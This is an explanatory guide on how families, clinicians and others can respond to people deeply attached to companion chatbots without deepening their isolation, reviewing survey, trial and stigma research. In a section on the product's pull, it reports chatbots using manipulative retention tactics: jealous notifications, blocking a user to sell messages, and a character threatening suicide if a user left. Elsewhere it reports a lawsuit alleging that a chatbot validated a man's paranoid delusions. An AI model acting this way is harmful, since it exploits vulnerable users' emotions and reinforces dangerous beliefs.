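# How to talk to people who are deeply attached to chatbots without driving them further in

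## Deep attachment to chatbots and how other people respond to it

Chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. Current ones run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to write plausible replies. People use them for homework, office work, medical questions and company. A companion user is anyone who uses a chatbot for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some choose an app built for this, such as Replika, where they name a character and decide whether it is a friend or a lover. Others use a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which its maker, OpenAI, presents mainly as a help with tasks.

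Some people who are deeply attached to a chatbot fall in love with it, and some are harmed. Relatives, clinicians, journalists and campaigners may try to reach those who are harmed, but a clumsy response may leave the person talking more to the chatbot and less to everyone else.

### How the bonds begin

Chatbots offer some of what people look for in a friend, and a few things no friend can. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 people who used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30 of them. Users of both products liked the emotional tone of the replies and how personalized they were. They also liked that the chatbot was always available and never lost patience.

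Knowing that a chatbot is a machine does little to prevent attachment. Grohol (2026) points out in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* that people still apply the manners of human conversation to computers, and that they confess more to them. In one experiment he describes, people who knew they were talking to a computer interviewer disclosed more symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress than people who knew they were talking to a human. Grohol explains that people disclose more easily when nobody is there to judge. Researchers who followed users of a social chatbot over time saw trust and self-disclosure grow together, much as they do between people.

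All of this applies regardless of how a company labels its product. Manoli and colleagues asked users to rank 16 roles that the chatbot might play for them. ChatGPT users ranked "assistant" first and Replika users ranked "friend" first, in line with how the products are marketed. But both groups ranked "advisor" near the top, and Replika users ranked "assistant" level with "partner". The overlap was only partial, since ChatGPT users ranked "partner" last.

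Many people become attached to a chatbot without meaning to. On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum, more than 27,000 members talk about their AI partners. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 1,506 of the forum's top-ranked posts. In 10.2% of posts, the writer had started with something else, usually a practical task, and drifted into a relationship. In 6.5%, the writer had deliberately sought an AI companion. The drift can be very gradual. One member opened a ChatGPT account to see what the fuss was about, began adding emoji and saying please and thank you, moved on to endearments, and finally named the chatbot Edgar Bloom.

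Those percentages are uncertain because five posts in six did not say how the relationship began, and a second language model given the same sorting job agreed only moderately with the first. Members also have a reason to say they fell in love by accident, since it sounds less desperate than looking for a partner. In *It's surprisingly easy to stumble into a relationship with an AI chatbot*, Williams quotes Constanze Albrecht, one of the researchers, as saying that "People don't set out to have emotional relationships with these chatbots," but in her own study, more than a third of the posts that gave an origin described a deliberate search.

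Still, people become attached by accident often enough for it to matter to a worried relative. The relative may not find a companion app, because the person may be using an ordinary chatbot like ChatGPT. Posts on the forum mentioned ChatGPT far more often than Replika (36.7% against 1.6%), although Replika users have their own forum, which exaggerates the gap. A person who never decided to start may also struggle to explain why they chose this.

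### How common it is

Figures in recent surveys range from 4% to 33%, mostly because the questions and the people surveyed differed. Three surveys covered American adults: Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot*, and *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. Gallup and Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab surveyed young people in 16 countries, and Gault (2026) reported the results in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

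| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Ever using chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Pew Research Center | The same adults | Ever using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Verasight | 1,000 US adults, November 2025 | Ever feeling an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot | 6% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adult internet users, May 2026 | Using a chatbot in the past six months for any of seven personal purposes, including amusement | 27% |
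| Gault | More than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 | Using AI as a companion | 33% |

The 27% is less alarming when broken down by use. Two thirds of those people had used a chatbot to entertain themselves, 20% had turned to one when lonely, and 9% had used one for romantic chat. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36% said they would not miss it at all. The 24% who would miss it a lot make up between 6% and 7% of adult internet users, which is close to Verasight's figure. A fair guess, then, is that a mid-single-digit percentage of American adults have a bond with a chatbot that they would be sorry to lose, and the percentage with a romance is probably smaller.

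Younger people are more likely to use chatbots for emotional support. One in five American adults under 30 does so, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. But calling a chatbot a "companion" doesn't always imply a close attachment. In most of the countries Gallup surveyed, young people were more likely to rate the quality of their AI companionship as medium than as high or low, and about 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship.

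### Attachment, dependence and delusion

Onlookers tend to run three different conditions together, and each calls for a different response.

Deep attachment is a lasting emotional bond with a chatbot that the person would grieve to lose. It is not necessarily harmful. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI wrote that they had a family, hobbies, social connections and a fulfilling job, and added, "And still – I love my AI."

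A person is dependent on a chatbot when they struggle to cut down their use even though it harms their life. A clear case would be someone who resolves every night to stop at midnight, talks until three, and is about to lose a job over it. But when one forum member applied for 13-hour shifts to pay for the subscription that would bring a companion back, an outsider could not tell from the post whether this was devotion or dependence. Researchers also have trouble telling the two apart. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found emotional dependency in 9.5% of posts, but one of the quotations they use to illustrate it is from a user who felt "like a good friend had died" when a chatbot disappeared. That grief shows attachment, but not that the person had tried to stop or that the use was harming them.

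Many users have questioned their own reliance on chatbots. In the Elon survey, 20% of companion users said they had used AI to assess whether their AI use was healthy or dependent.

Deep attachment to a chatbot is different from delusion, which is a fixed false belief that evidence does not shift. In August 2025 a man in Connecticut killed his elderly mother after spending hours talking to ChatGPT. According to a later lawsuit, the chatbot had validated his paranoid delusions and helped convince him that she was a threat. Someone with such delusions may not be fond of the chatbot at all, and most people who are fond of one have none. The users Manoli and colleagues interviewed were deeply attached to their chatbots but denied that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. A minority in the survey (27.7% of Replika users and 8.9% of ChatGPT users) thought that some AI is already sentient, meaning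 able to feel. Whether any AI is sentient is disputed, and this belief is not a sign of psychosis.

### How other people respond

Mockery is the most visible response. Alarm is probably more common among people who care about the user, and it often turns into argument, with a relative trying to prove that the chatbot feels nothing. Some parents and partners then take the phone or demand that the user delete the account. Other people are indifferent, which is easy to overlook because they do nothing. Some are curious and ask what the person talks about with the chatbot and what they get from it.

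People in the same household can react differently. A parent on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI described telling their two children about an AI boyfriend modelled on the rapper Drake. The older child stared, and the younger one asked to join the late-night studio sessions.

More Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress, according to Yam (2026), writing for Pew in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*. On loneliness, 39% said chatbots hurt and 19% said they help, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*. More than four in ten took neither side.

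The best single record of what people say when they speak freely is a YouTube comment section. In *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, Shekhar and Mabaso (2026) analysed all 8,757 comments they could retrieve under a report by the Australian television programme *60 Minutes*. Viewers were responding to a video that opens with a retired professor who describes her AI companion as her husband, and later turns to a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a companion app.

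Software scored 38.9% of the comments as positive in wording, 35.3% as negative and the rest as neutral. A second program grouped comments by shared vocabulary. One group, 2.7% of the total, expressed ridicule and disbelief ("lol", "wtf"). Another, which the researchers labelled alarm, made up 9.1% and used words such as "sad", "scary" and "pathetic". A further 11.6% mixed religious language with phrases like "need help". Contempt is hard to count because the alarm group includes words like "pathetic". Positive wording doesn't necessarily mean approval, since the software looks words up in a list and cannot reliably detect sarcasm.

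Shekhar and Mabaso also closely read 527 comments from the most-liked threads. Some were harsh. One commenter called companion users delusional and wrote, "They just want selfish, instant gratification." Others attributed the attachment to earlier experiences, such as abusive partners, bullying, or friends who vanished. One wrote, "AI is not replacing real connection, it's replacing disappointment." Several blamed the loss of neighbourhoods and free places to meet. One commenter accused another of failing to listen and said this was exactly why people choose AI.

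One comment section doesn't represent public opinion, and nobody knows how many of the commenters used companion chatbots themselves. But it does show that an attached person who looks for other people's reactions will find sympathy and contempt in the same thread.

Contempt for people who are deeply attached to chatbots is a form of public stigma, which is other people's devaluing of a person because of a trait or habit. Anticipated stigma is a person's expectation of being devalued if others find out, and it can keep someone silent even if they have never heard an unkind word. Self-stigma is public stigma that a person has come to apply to themselves. Reactance, a separate process, is the anger and counter-arguing that arise when a message seems to threaten a person's freedom to choose. Even a kind message can provoke it if it sounds like an order.

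### What it means to push someone further in

In the same *60 Minutes* report, Raffaele Ciriello, an academic at the University of Sydney, warned that public stigma can deepen users' reliance on the AI as their only source of comfort. The reasoning is that someone who is mocked stops confiding in people but still needs to confide, and a chatbot is available that won't mock them. This is an expert's hypothesis, though, and testing it requires defining what counts as making things worse.

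A response drives someone further in if it makes them rely more on the chatbot, become more secretive about it, or have less contact with other people. All three are observable, at least in principle. Signs of reliance include how many hours the person uses the chatbot and which problems they take to it first. A person who has become secretive may stop mentioning the chatbot or turn the screen away. Calls, meals and visits indicate how much contact they have with other people.

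The three can change separately. A teenager whose parents have shouted about an app may stop opening it in front of them and use it in the bedroom at night instead. The parents may think the shouting worked, but the teenager relies on the app as much as before and is more secretive about it, and the parents can no longer see what happens next. Conversely, when someone's use climbs after a quarrel, the quarrel may not be the cause. Their use might have climbed anyway, for instance because of a bereavement or a lost job.

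Telling cause from coincidence normally takes a randomised trial, which assigns treatments by chance, but there are almost no such trials for this problem. Researchers have run randomised trials of chatbots as therapy, but Grohol notes that research on romantic use is at an early stage and observational. Even a good trial of chatbot use would not show how a relative should respond. That would require randomly assigning families, clinicians or campaigners to different ways of responding, then following the attached person for months.

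Most of the usable evidence comes from fields where people have faced a similar task for longer. Research on smoking and body weight has examined how shame affects behaviour. Addiction services have trained relatives to deal with someone who refuses help, and clinicians who treat psychosis have had to respond to false beliefs without driving the patient away. Deradicalisation workers approach strangers who have good reason to distrust them.

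The comparisons are imperfect. Smoking harms nearly everyone who does it for long enough, whereas a deep attachment to a chatbot may harm nobody. Someone who has just quarrelled about their chatbot use can also discuss the quarrel with the chatbot within seconds, and it may well take their side. In the Elon survey, 55% of companion users said that AI validates their feelings, and 35% said that their chatbot at times agrees with them too much. A method that merely annoys a smoker could therefore do more harm when used with a chatbot user.

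## Working out whether the attachment is doing harm

When a relative discovers that someone loves a chatbot, it is better to find out whether anything is wrong before deciding what to say. If someone is content with an AI companion and their sister reacts as if they were ill, they learn not to raise the subject with her again. She may then be the last to hear if the use later becomes a problem. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) quote a young man who thought secrecy was the worst part of having an AI partner: "If you tell someone, they will say that you are crazy."

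Tolerant friends and relatives can make the opposite mistake and overlook harm. A woman in the same study was skipping classes to chat, and a friend determined to respect her choices might never have asked whether she was going to class.

### What companion use does to well-being

Chatbots do relieve loneliness for a while. For *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a warm, empathetic version reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. A helpful but unempathetic version had a small effect, and a deliberately useless one had none. In a further study, people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week and again reported feeling better.

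Evidence on repeated use is mixed. PsyPost describes a study in which loneliness fell further among students who used Replika than among students relying on standard psychological support. But a team led by Ruo-Ning Li found less benefit in *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, a study of 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, some students texted a chatbot every day, some texted a fellow student they didn't know, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a person. It fell by about 2% among those who used the chatbot, no more than among those who kept the journal, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). The chatbot did reduce negative mood more than journaling, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). So a user who says the chatbot cheers them up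 is probably right, but they may still be as lonely as before.

The largest trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), found harm. It asked a randomly chosen half of its French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the total as 12,365 participants. People in the first group rated their conversations as pleasant, but by the end of the month they were lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group, reported more depressed mood, and ate more dinners alone.

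People were randomly chosen to be asked to chat, so this result is causal, but the harm may be slight. When Fréget, Reshef and Senik registered the trial as *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), they planned a sample large enough to detect a change as small as 0.06 standard deviations. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 52nd, which is too little for a relative to notice.

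These participants also talked to a chatbot because researchers had asked them to, which may matter. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), another 28-day randomised trial, found that the benefit depended on people choosing AI themselves.

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, about half for two weeks and the rest, as a control group, for one day. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the control group. The two-week group also met others in person more often, and some asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have typed into a chatbot. Their mood and broader psychological well-being did not measurably change.

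This study only weakly supports taking a companion chatbot away from someone who loves it, because about 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks and all of them had agreed in advance to stop using it.

Most of the evidence on people who seek companionship from chatbots is observational, so it shows that two things go together without showing which causes which. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. About 12% named companionship as their main reason for using it. Their well-being was about half a standard deviation lower than other users', roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 32nd. The gap was wider among people who used the chatbots intensively and among those who confided more in them.

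Across the whole sample, however, heavier use was associated with higher well-being. Users who took pride in their use or found it meaningful did well, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). Hours of use are therefore a poor indicator of harm.

People with fewer friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, so part of the gap in well-being probably existed before they started using one. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that the link between companionship use and well-being depended on the size of someone's social network. Stanford HAI's headline suggests that the harm is greater for isolated people, which is plausible but not supported by that finding.

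A year later, many of the same researchers surveyed Character.AI users again for *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). People who had used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so. Heavier users at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The indirect link from chatbot use to well-being through in-person contact was tiny, about 0.02 standard deviations. The follow-up survey measured all three things at once, so it can't rule out that unhappy people withdrew first and chatted more afterwards. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered it.

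In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over 12 months and found signs that emotional isolation and social chatbot use reinforce each other. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and those whose use had risen then tended to feel even more isolated. When the researchers used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still tended to use chatbots more later, but increased use did not predict feeling less connected. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that the researchers urged caution because their analyses were exploratory.

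Evidence from Reddit is similarly mixed. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared how the posts of 3,451 Replika users and a matched group changed from the year before the Replika users joined Replika forums to the year after. Relative to the matched group, Replika users began to write more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, but also more about other people. Matching cannot rule out that something else went wrong in their lives around the time they took up the app.

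The most useful thing to look at is contact with other people. Time with friends and family fell in the French trial, rose when ChatGPT users gave up AI, and was lower among heavy Character.AI users. A relative can ask about it without prying into anyone's chats, and will often learn more from "Who have you had dinner with this week?" than from "How long were you on there?" They may also notice a problem that the user's mood hides. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which users' mental health improved while their relationships with people suffered.

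### What young adults in AI relationships describe

Readers can learn little about any one person from averages, but interviews supply some of the missing detail. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. Because the group was small and recruited largely through online forums, the interviews cannot show how common any experience is.

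Most of these users thought the relationship had done them good overall. One autistic man's family tells him to use his companion app when he has a meltdown, and after about 20 minutes he comes back to the living room calm. A woman with depression and anxiety took her medication more reliably because her companion nudged her. Another described her companion as "a trial run" for human relationships. It gave her pep talks, and she arrived at college confident enough to approach people she would otherwise have avoided.

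The harms were just as concrete. The woman who skipped classes had also stopped studying for exams, and at one point she chatted from the time she woke up until she fell asleep. Another participant found herself less interested in talking to her boyfriend. Some had come to expect things from human partners that only software could provide, such as unconditional acceptance.

Benefit and harm often occurred together. One woman, whose family tended to lash out, credited her companion with teaching her to pause before doing the same. She also called the relationship "an addiction that keeps me coming back" and felt she had lost some of her ability to comfort other people.

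Some of the relationships faded without anyone intervening. One man lost interest once his exams were over. A woman who had turned to a chatbot after a breakup deleted the app about two months later, when she was seeing friends again. Other people found it much harder to leave. Seven of the 16 people had broken up with a companion, and five of those seven went back.

### The product's own pull

The product itself may make leaving harder. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports that many of the same participants' chatbots ended nearly every message with another question, so the conversation never reached a natural stopping point. When one student wrote that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. Another companion sent a woman jealous notifications while she was visiting her boyfriend.

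Some of this behaviour makes money. One woman's AI boyfriend would block her after an argument, and she would use up her free messages trying to win him back, then have to pay for more. In the most disturbing case, a possessive character begged a woman not to leave and threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't real, but it still frightened her enough to put her off trying another AI relationship.

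Chen and Hiniker call these "relationship-based deceptive patterns", features that serve the product by exploiting people's impulse to look after a relationship. They argue that companies design companions to hold on to users. The chats show what the chatbots wrote, but they are weaker evidence of what anyone intended. A language model can pick up jealous pleading from fiction, and another user had created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a possessive man in a book.

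A relative should not assume that someone who keeps going back to a chatbot is weak-willed. They could ask what the chatbot does when the person tries to say goodbye. Participants mostly blamed the company, not their companion, when an update or a new restriction spoiled things, so a relative can probably criticise an app's tactics without seeming to insult the companion.

### Four cases

For practical purposes, an attached person is content and connected, dependent, holding false beliefs, or in danger. These categories are a rule of thumb for deciding what to do next, not a diagnosis.

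| Case | Signs | Questions to ask | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content and connected | Sleep, work and friendships are holding up; a day without the chatbot is no great trouble | What do you like about it? Who else would you call on a bad day? | Keep the person's trust and leave the chatbot alone |
| Dependent | Failed attempts to cut down; lost sleep, classes, money or friends | Have you ever tried to use it less? What happened? What have you stopped doing? | Help the person regain control and recover what the chatbot has displaced |
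| Holding false beliefs | Certainty that contrary evidence does not shift; plans or decisions that rest on it | How sure are you? Could there be another explanation? What are you going to do about it? | Remain someone they will talk to, and arrange a clinical assessment |
| In danger | Talk of suicide or of hurting someone; days without sleep or food; abruptly stopping essential medication | Are you thinking about killing yourself? Is anyone else at risk? | Get everyone safe today, with emergency help if necessary |

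A helper should check first for danger, then for false beliefs, then for dependence. A person can have more than one of these problems, and the response should start with the most urgent. Someone who is both dependent and suicidal needs help with the suicide risk before the screen time.

Contentment and dependence are easy to confuse because both can involve hours of chatting every evening. Someone who has never tried to cut down has no failed attempts to report, so the next thing to ask is what they used to do each week and no longer do. If nobody can think of anything, there may be no problem.

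Role-play can alarm an outsider who mistakes it for a false belief. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study told her chatbot companion that she was pregnant, and they went through prenatal checkups and bought baby clothes together. But she had invented the child to keep the chatbot company when she returned to the real world, so she evidently knew the difference between the role-play and reality.

Four of the 16 participants wondered whether their relationship might cross into a shared reality, in this life or the next, or firmly believed that it might. One man heard a noise on his way home one night, thought his companion might have come to find him, and stopped to look around for a long time. He later recognised this as a fixation. Someone who can step back from an idea like this is less worrying than someone who cannot, but a relative who heard the story that night would have had good reason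 to keep asking about it.

Another man told his companion that he would go to her when he died, and he imagined waking up in her arms. Many religious people expect reunions after death, so the belief alone doesn't show that he was ill. But it does make death more appealing, and anyone who hears something similar should ask directly whether the person is thinking about suicide.

### Choosing a goal

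Cutting down on chatbot use may only take away a pleasure from someone who is content and connected, though relatives tend to assume that less use is the goal. The autistic man's family would probably face more meltdowns if they confiscated his phone.

Even when someone is dependent on a chatbot, it often makes sense to start with what is missing from their life. One participant went back to his companions about a year after leaving because he was lonely, and he thought he would need them less if he had a more active social life. A weekly dinner with a friend may help someone like him more than a time limit. A good dinner is progress even if the chatting continues. When the chatting itself keeps the person from sleeping or finishing their degree, they do need to cut down, preferably at a pace they choose.

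Cutting back on the chatbot is more urgent when the person has false beliefs, because a chatbot that agrees with a delusion can strengthen it. But a relative who starts by demanding that the person cut back may be shut out before a clinician has seen them.

### An ambiguous case

It is hard to tell whether the attachment was harming the young man who expected people to call him crazy. He was 24 and had been in a relationship with ChatGPT for six months to a year. He used to take medication for anxiety, particularly around exams. His companion helped him manage stress and suggested things he could do for his physical health, and he stopped taking the medication and gave up therapy. He said his anxiety was much better and the relationship had been really good for him.

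Suppose his sister had found out while this was going on. She would first need to check whether he was in danger, because some anxiety drugs cause serious withdrawal symptoms when people stop them suddenly. She would need to know what he had been taking, how he came off it, whether his doctor knew, and whether he had thought about suicide.

He told the researchers that it felt really bad to be reminded mid-conversation that he was talking to an AI. He accepted that fact even though he disliked it, so false beliefs seem unlikely.

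Dependence is harder to rule out. He kept the relationship secret, which can be a warning sign, but that may be because a girlfriend had once repeated something he told her in confidence and it spread among his friends. He described no missed classes and no failed attempts to stop. But when a message from his companion raised the question of whether he would leave once life improved, he asked what was worrying it. Someone who reacts like that could find it hard to leave.

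He seems closest to content and connected, provided that his answers about the medication are reassuring. His sister's goal would be to get him to talk to whoever prescribed it. Chen and Hiniker cite earlier work recommending that patients and therapists decide together when to end treatment, and he doesn't mention any such discussion in his account. If she began by demanding that he delete ChatGPT, she might never get to ask about the medication.

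She would also have reason to check again before his next exams, when the anxiety was most likely to return, and to notice whether he was still seeing his friends. By the time the researchers interviewed him, the relationship had ended.

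## Deciding whether shame can help: evidence from smoking, weight and conspiracy beliefs

Someone who thinks an attachment is harmful may want to shame the person out of it, and the decline of smoking gives some reason to think that could work. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 21% in 2005 to 14% in 2017, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Shaming Smokers Actually Increases Their Urge to Light Up*, and smoking was becoming less respectable during those years. But taxes and smoking bans probably helped too, so the decline alone doesn't show that shame works. Without trials on companion users, the rest of the evidence has to come from other habits and beliefs that attract contempt.

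### How stigma could deepen a habit

Suppose a man talks to a companion app every evening. At work he hears colleagues laughing about people with AI girlfriends. He concludes that they would laugh at him too, which is an example of anticipated stigma.

So he hides the habit. He stops mentioning his evenings and turns down drinks where someone might ask about them. His friends then can't notice that he is sleeping badly or offer him company, and he becomes lonelier and more ashamed. Because the app reliably makes him feel better, he opens it earlier and stays longer, which gives him more to hide.

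This loop breaks if any step fails. For example, he might confide in a friend, or find the shame so unpleasant that he deletes the app. Each step therefore needs its own evidence.

### Hiding the habit and losing help

Some people hide habits that others condemn, even from those whose job is to help. *Improving behavioural interventions in healthcare to address the needs of disadvantaged groups* (Gkiouleka, Harasgama and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 23 qualitative studies in which pregnant women often hid their smoking from health professionals to avoid judgement. Such studies can't show how many women do this.

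The same paper cites British evidence that pregnant smokers engage more with help when it comes through something like a phone app, which protects them from feeling judged. This suggests that shaming companion users could backfire, because while a smoker who turns to software to avoid judgement may find a stop-smoking programme, a companion user would go back to the chatbot.

Lewis, Rowa-Dewar and O'Donnell (2020), in *Stigma and Smoking in the Home*, interviewed seven Scottish parents who had agreed to try nicotine replacement so that they could stop smoking indoors. Some only gradually revealed how much they had been smoking at home. Two never collected the free nicotine replacement, and said this was because pharmacy staff had treated them badly in the past. One of them had felt that staff thought she was stupid when she went in for her son's medicine, and that visit, though unrelated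 to smoking, helped put her off collecting the nicotine replacement.

A trial summarised by the North American Quitline Consortium (NAQC) tested a proactive programme, which offers smokers help without waiting for them to ask. The programme nearly doubled the odds of quitting among smokers who perceived little stigma (an odds ratio of 1.94, where 1 means no effect), but made almost no difference among those who perceived more (1.04). The high-stigma smokers were more motivated to quit, so they seem to have wanted to stop but gained almost nothing from the offer. However, researchers can't randomly assign perceived stigma, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

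But shame doesn't always silence people. In *Anti-smoking social norms are associated with increased cessation behaviours*, Schoenaker, Brennan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 1,348 Australian smokers twice, about a week apart. Those who felt embarrassed to tell people they smoked were somewhat more likely to discuss quitting with family or friends during that week (odds ratio 1.43). They were no less likely to seek help from sources such as a quitline or a doctor.

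Chatbot use is easier to hide than smoking because it leaves no smell. A smoker's family usually knows, whether or not the smoker wants to talk about it, but the family of a companion chatbot user may not know until someone tells them.

### Distress and the return to the habit

*Moving toward or away from a group identity* (Branscombe, 2012) describes experiments in which a single rejection by a prejudiced person could lower someone's well-being. The harm depended on how far the person took it as a sign of further rejection to come. A sneer from one odd stranger should therefore do less harm than the same sneer repeated by colleagues and relatives and in newspapers.

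Some experiments suggest that this kind of distress sends people back to the habit. The Carlat Report's *Stigmatizing smoking* describes one in which 77 smokers went 12 hours without a cigarette, then were randomly given either a reminder of how others judge smokers or a control message. Those who got the reminder were less able to resist smoking. UCLA Anderson Review's explanation is that being stereotyped increases anxiety and weakens self-control.

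Research on weight has produced a similar result. In an experiment with 93 female students, described in *Higher-weight social identity as a risk and protective factor*, some read a news article about job discrimination against heavier people and others read a neutral article. Among women who thought of themselves as overweight, those who read the discrimination article then ate more calories and felt less able to control their eating. The article had no such effect on women who did not think of themselves as overweight.

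That result is less certain than it looks. *Internalised Weight Stigma Moderates the Impact of a Stigmatising Prime on Eating* counts only four earlier studies that measured how much people ate after seeing stigmatising material, and their results conflicted. *Food Addiction and Psychosocial Adversity* describes weight stigma as a "vicious cycle" in which stress hormones drive people to eat, and cites a national sample of 5,129 people in which those who had faced weight discrimination overate more. But a survey like this can't show which came first, because overeating can also lead to weight gain and so to more discrimination. Showing that would take a study that follows people for years.

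In other experiments, distress pushed smokers towards quitting. *Stigma and smoking* describes how Helweg-Larsen and a colleague had smokers play an online ball-tossing game with two people they believed to be non-smokers. The other players stopped throwing the ball to some of the smokers, who became more stressed but also saw their health as at greater risk and became more interested in quitting. Many assumed they had been excluded for smoking, even when the other players couldn't have known that they smoked.

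Helweg-Larsen suggests that an interest in quitting may signal a wish to be accepted again. If so, it is weak evidence of change, because saying you want to quit is much easier than quitting. A teenager whose family mocks a chatbot companion can say "I'm over it" the same evening and keep the app.

How someone reacts to shame may depend on whether they believe they can stop. Fred Hutch's *Smoking stigma can hurt efforts to quit* (2015) reports on a review of studies in which smokers described themselves as outcasts, low-lifes and lepers. Some said that efforts to make smoking unacceptable had strengthened their intention to quit, while others described low self-esteem and hopelessness. Shame and guilt grew after failed attempts to quit. Medical Xpress' *Anti-smoking messages backfire* (2015), which covers the same review, lists relapse and self-imposed isolation among the outcomes of stigma.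 This is a reason not to shame anyone who is dependent on a chatbot, since failed attempts to cut down are part of dependence.

### Turning to fellow users

Stigma could also entrench a habit by pushing people towards others who share it. This idea underlies the rejection-identification model, which Branscombe, Schmitt and Harvey (1999) proposed in *Perceiving Pervasive Discrimination Among African Americans*. According to the model, when people see prejudice against them as a stable fact of life, the rejection directly harms their well-being, but it also leads them to identify more strongly with their own group, and belonging to the group protects their well-being.

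The model describes a healthy way of coping with racism, and nobody should want African Americans to identify less with one another. But the same process could make a habit harder to quit. If mockery drives people who use companion chatbots to a forum of fellow users, they may find good company there, but leaving the chatbot could then mean losing human friends as well.

Body piercing is a closer comparison than race because people choose it. *Rebels with a Cause* (Jetten, Branscombe and colleagues, 2001) found that pierced people who perceived more discrimination identified more strongly with other pierced people. Those who identified more strongly also tried harder to set their group apart from the mainstream.

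The model doesn't always hold. *Consequences of Perceived Personal and Group Discrimination* lists studies that support it among women, older adults, and Black and Latino Americans, and others that found partial support or none. Rejection can also make people feel worse about their group. *The costs of peer ethnic discrimination* links discrimination by peers to minority teenagers feeling more negative about their own ethnicity.

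People draw closer to their group especially when they think their treatment is unjustified, according to *Do Members of Disadvantaged Groups Explain Group Status With Group Stereotypes?*. It may also matter who rejects them. According to the title of a 2022 paper listed in Exaly's *Jolanda Jetten publications by year*, perceived discrimination strengthened conspiracy believers' identification as "conspiracy theorists" when it came from powerholders but not from the general public. Contempt from a minister or television programme may therefore do more to unite companion users than jeers from a commenter.

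Companion users who want a group can easily find one on a forum such as r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. Many others use a chatbot alone and have never thought of themselves as part of a group. They can learn that the forum exists from a news story that mocks it.

### The case for shame

Smokers who feel embarrassed try to quit more often. In the Australian study, 31% felt embarrassed to tell people they smoked, and their odds of trying to quit over the following week were about twice those of other smokers (odds ratio 2.15). About 6% of the sample tried to quit that week, or roughly 9% of embarrassed smokers and 4% of the rest. Embarrassed smokers also had more than twice the odds of setting a firm date to quit, and of cutting down in small ways such as stubbing out a cigarette early.

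Schoenaker and colleagues looked for signs of harm among both poorer and better-off smokers and found none on any of the seven outcomes they measured. They adjusted for how addicted people were, how recently they had tried to quit, and how many anti-smoking advertisements had been on television. They concluded that there was no reason to fear that making smoking less acceptable would undermine quitting.

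Other studies have found similar results. Helweg-Larsen's *Does Moralization Motivate Smokers to Quit?* followed Danish and American smokers over time. Danes who saw smoking as more of a moral matter at the start later smoked less, but the study found no such link among Americans. *The stigmatization dilemma in public health policy* (Ploug, Holm and Gjerris, 2015) cites a cohort study in which smokers who perceived strong anti-smoking norms were more likely to try to quit and to succeed.

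People who have been shamed sometimes say the shame helped, too. One of the Scottish mothers remembered the "dirtiest looks" her partner, who also smoked, gave her for wanting a cigarette just after she learned she was pregnant. Lewis and colleagues thought those looks strongly influenced her decision to quit.

This evidence counts against the claim that shame never works, but it has gaps. The Australian follow-up lasted about a week, and only 2.7% of the smokers had quit and stayed off cigarettes by the end, too few to analyse. Schoenaker and colleagues mention a study in which smokers in Mexico who believed that society was marginalising them were less likely to quit successfully, while smokers in Uruguay showed no such link. Shame may do more to prompt attempts to quit than to help them succeed. People on the verge of quitting may also feel more embarrassed about still smoking, and the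 statistical adjustments can only partly rule this out.

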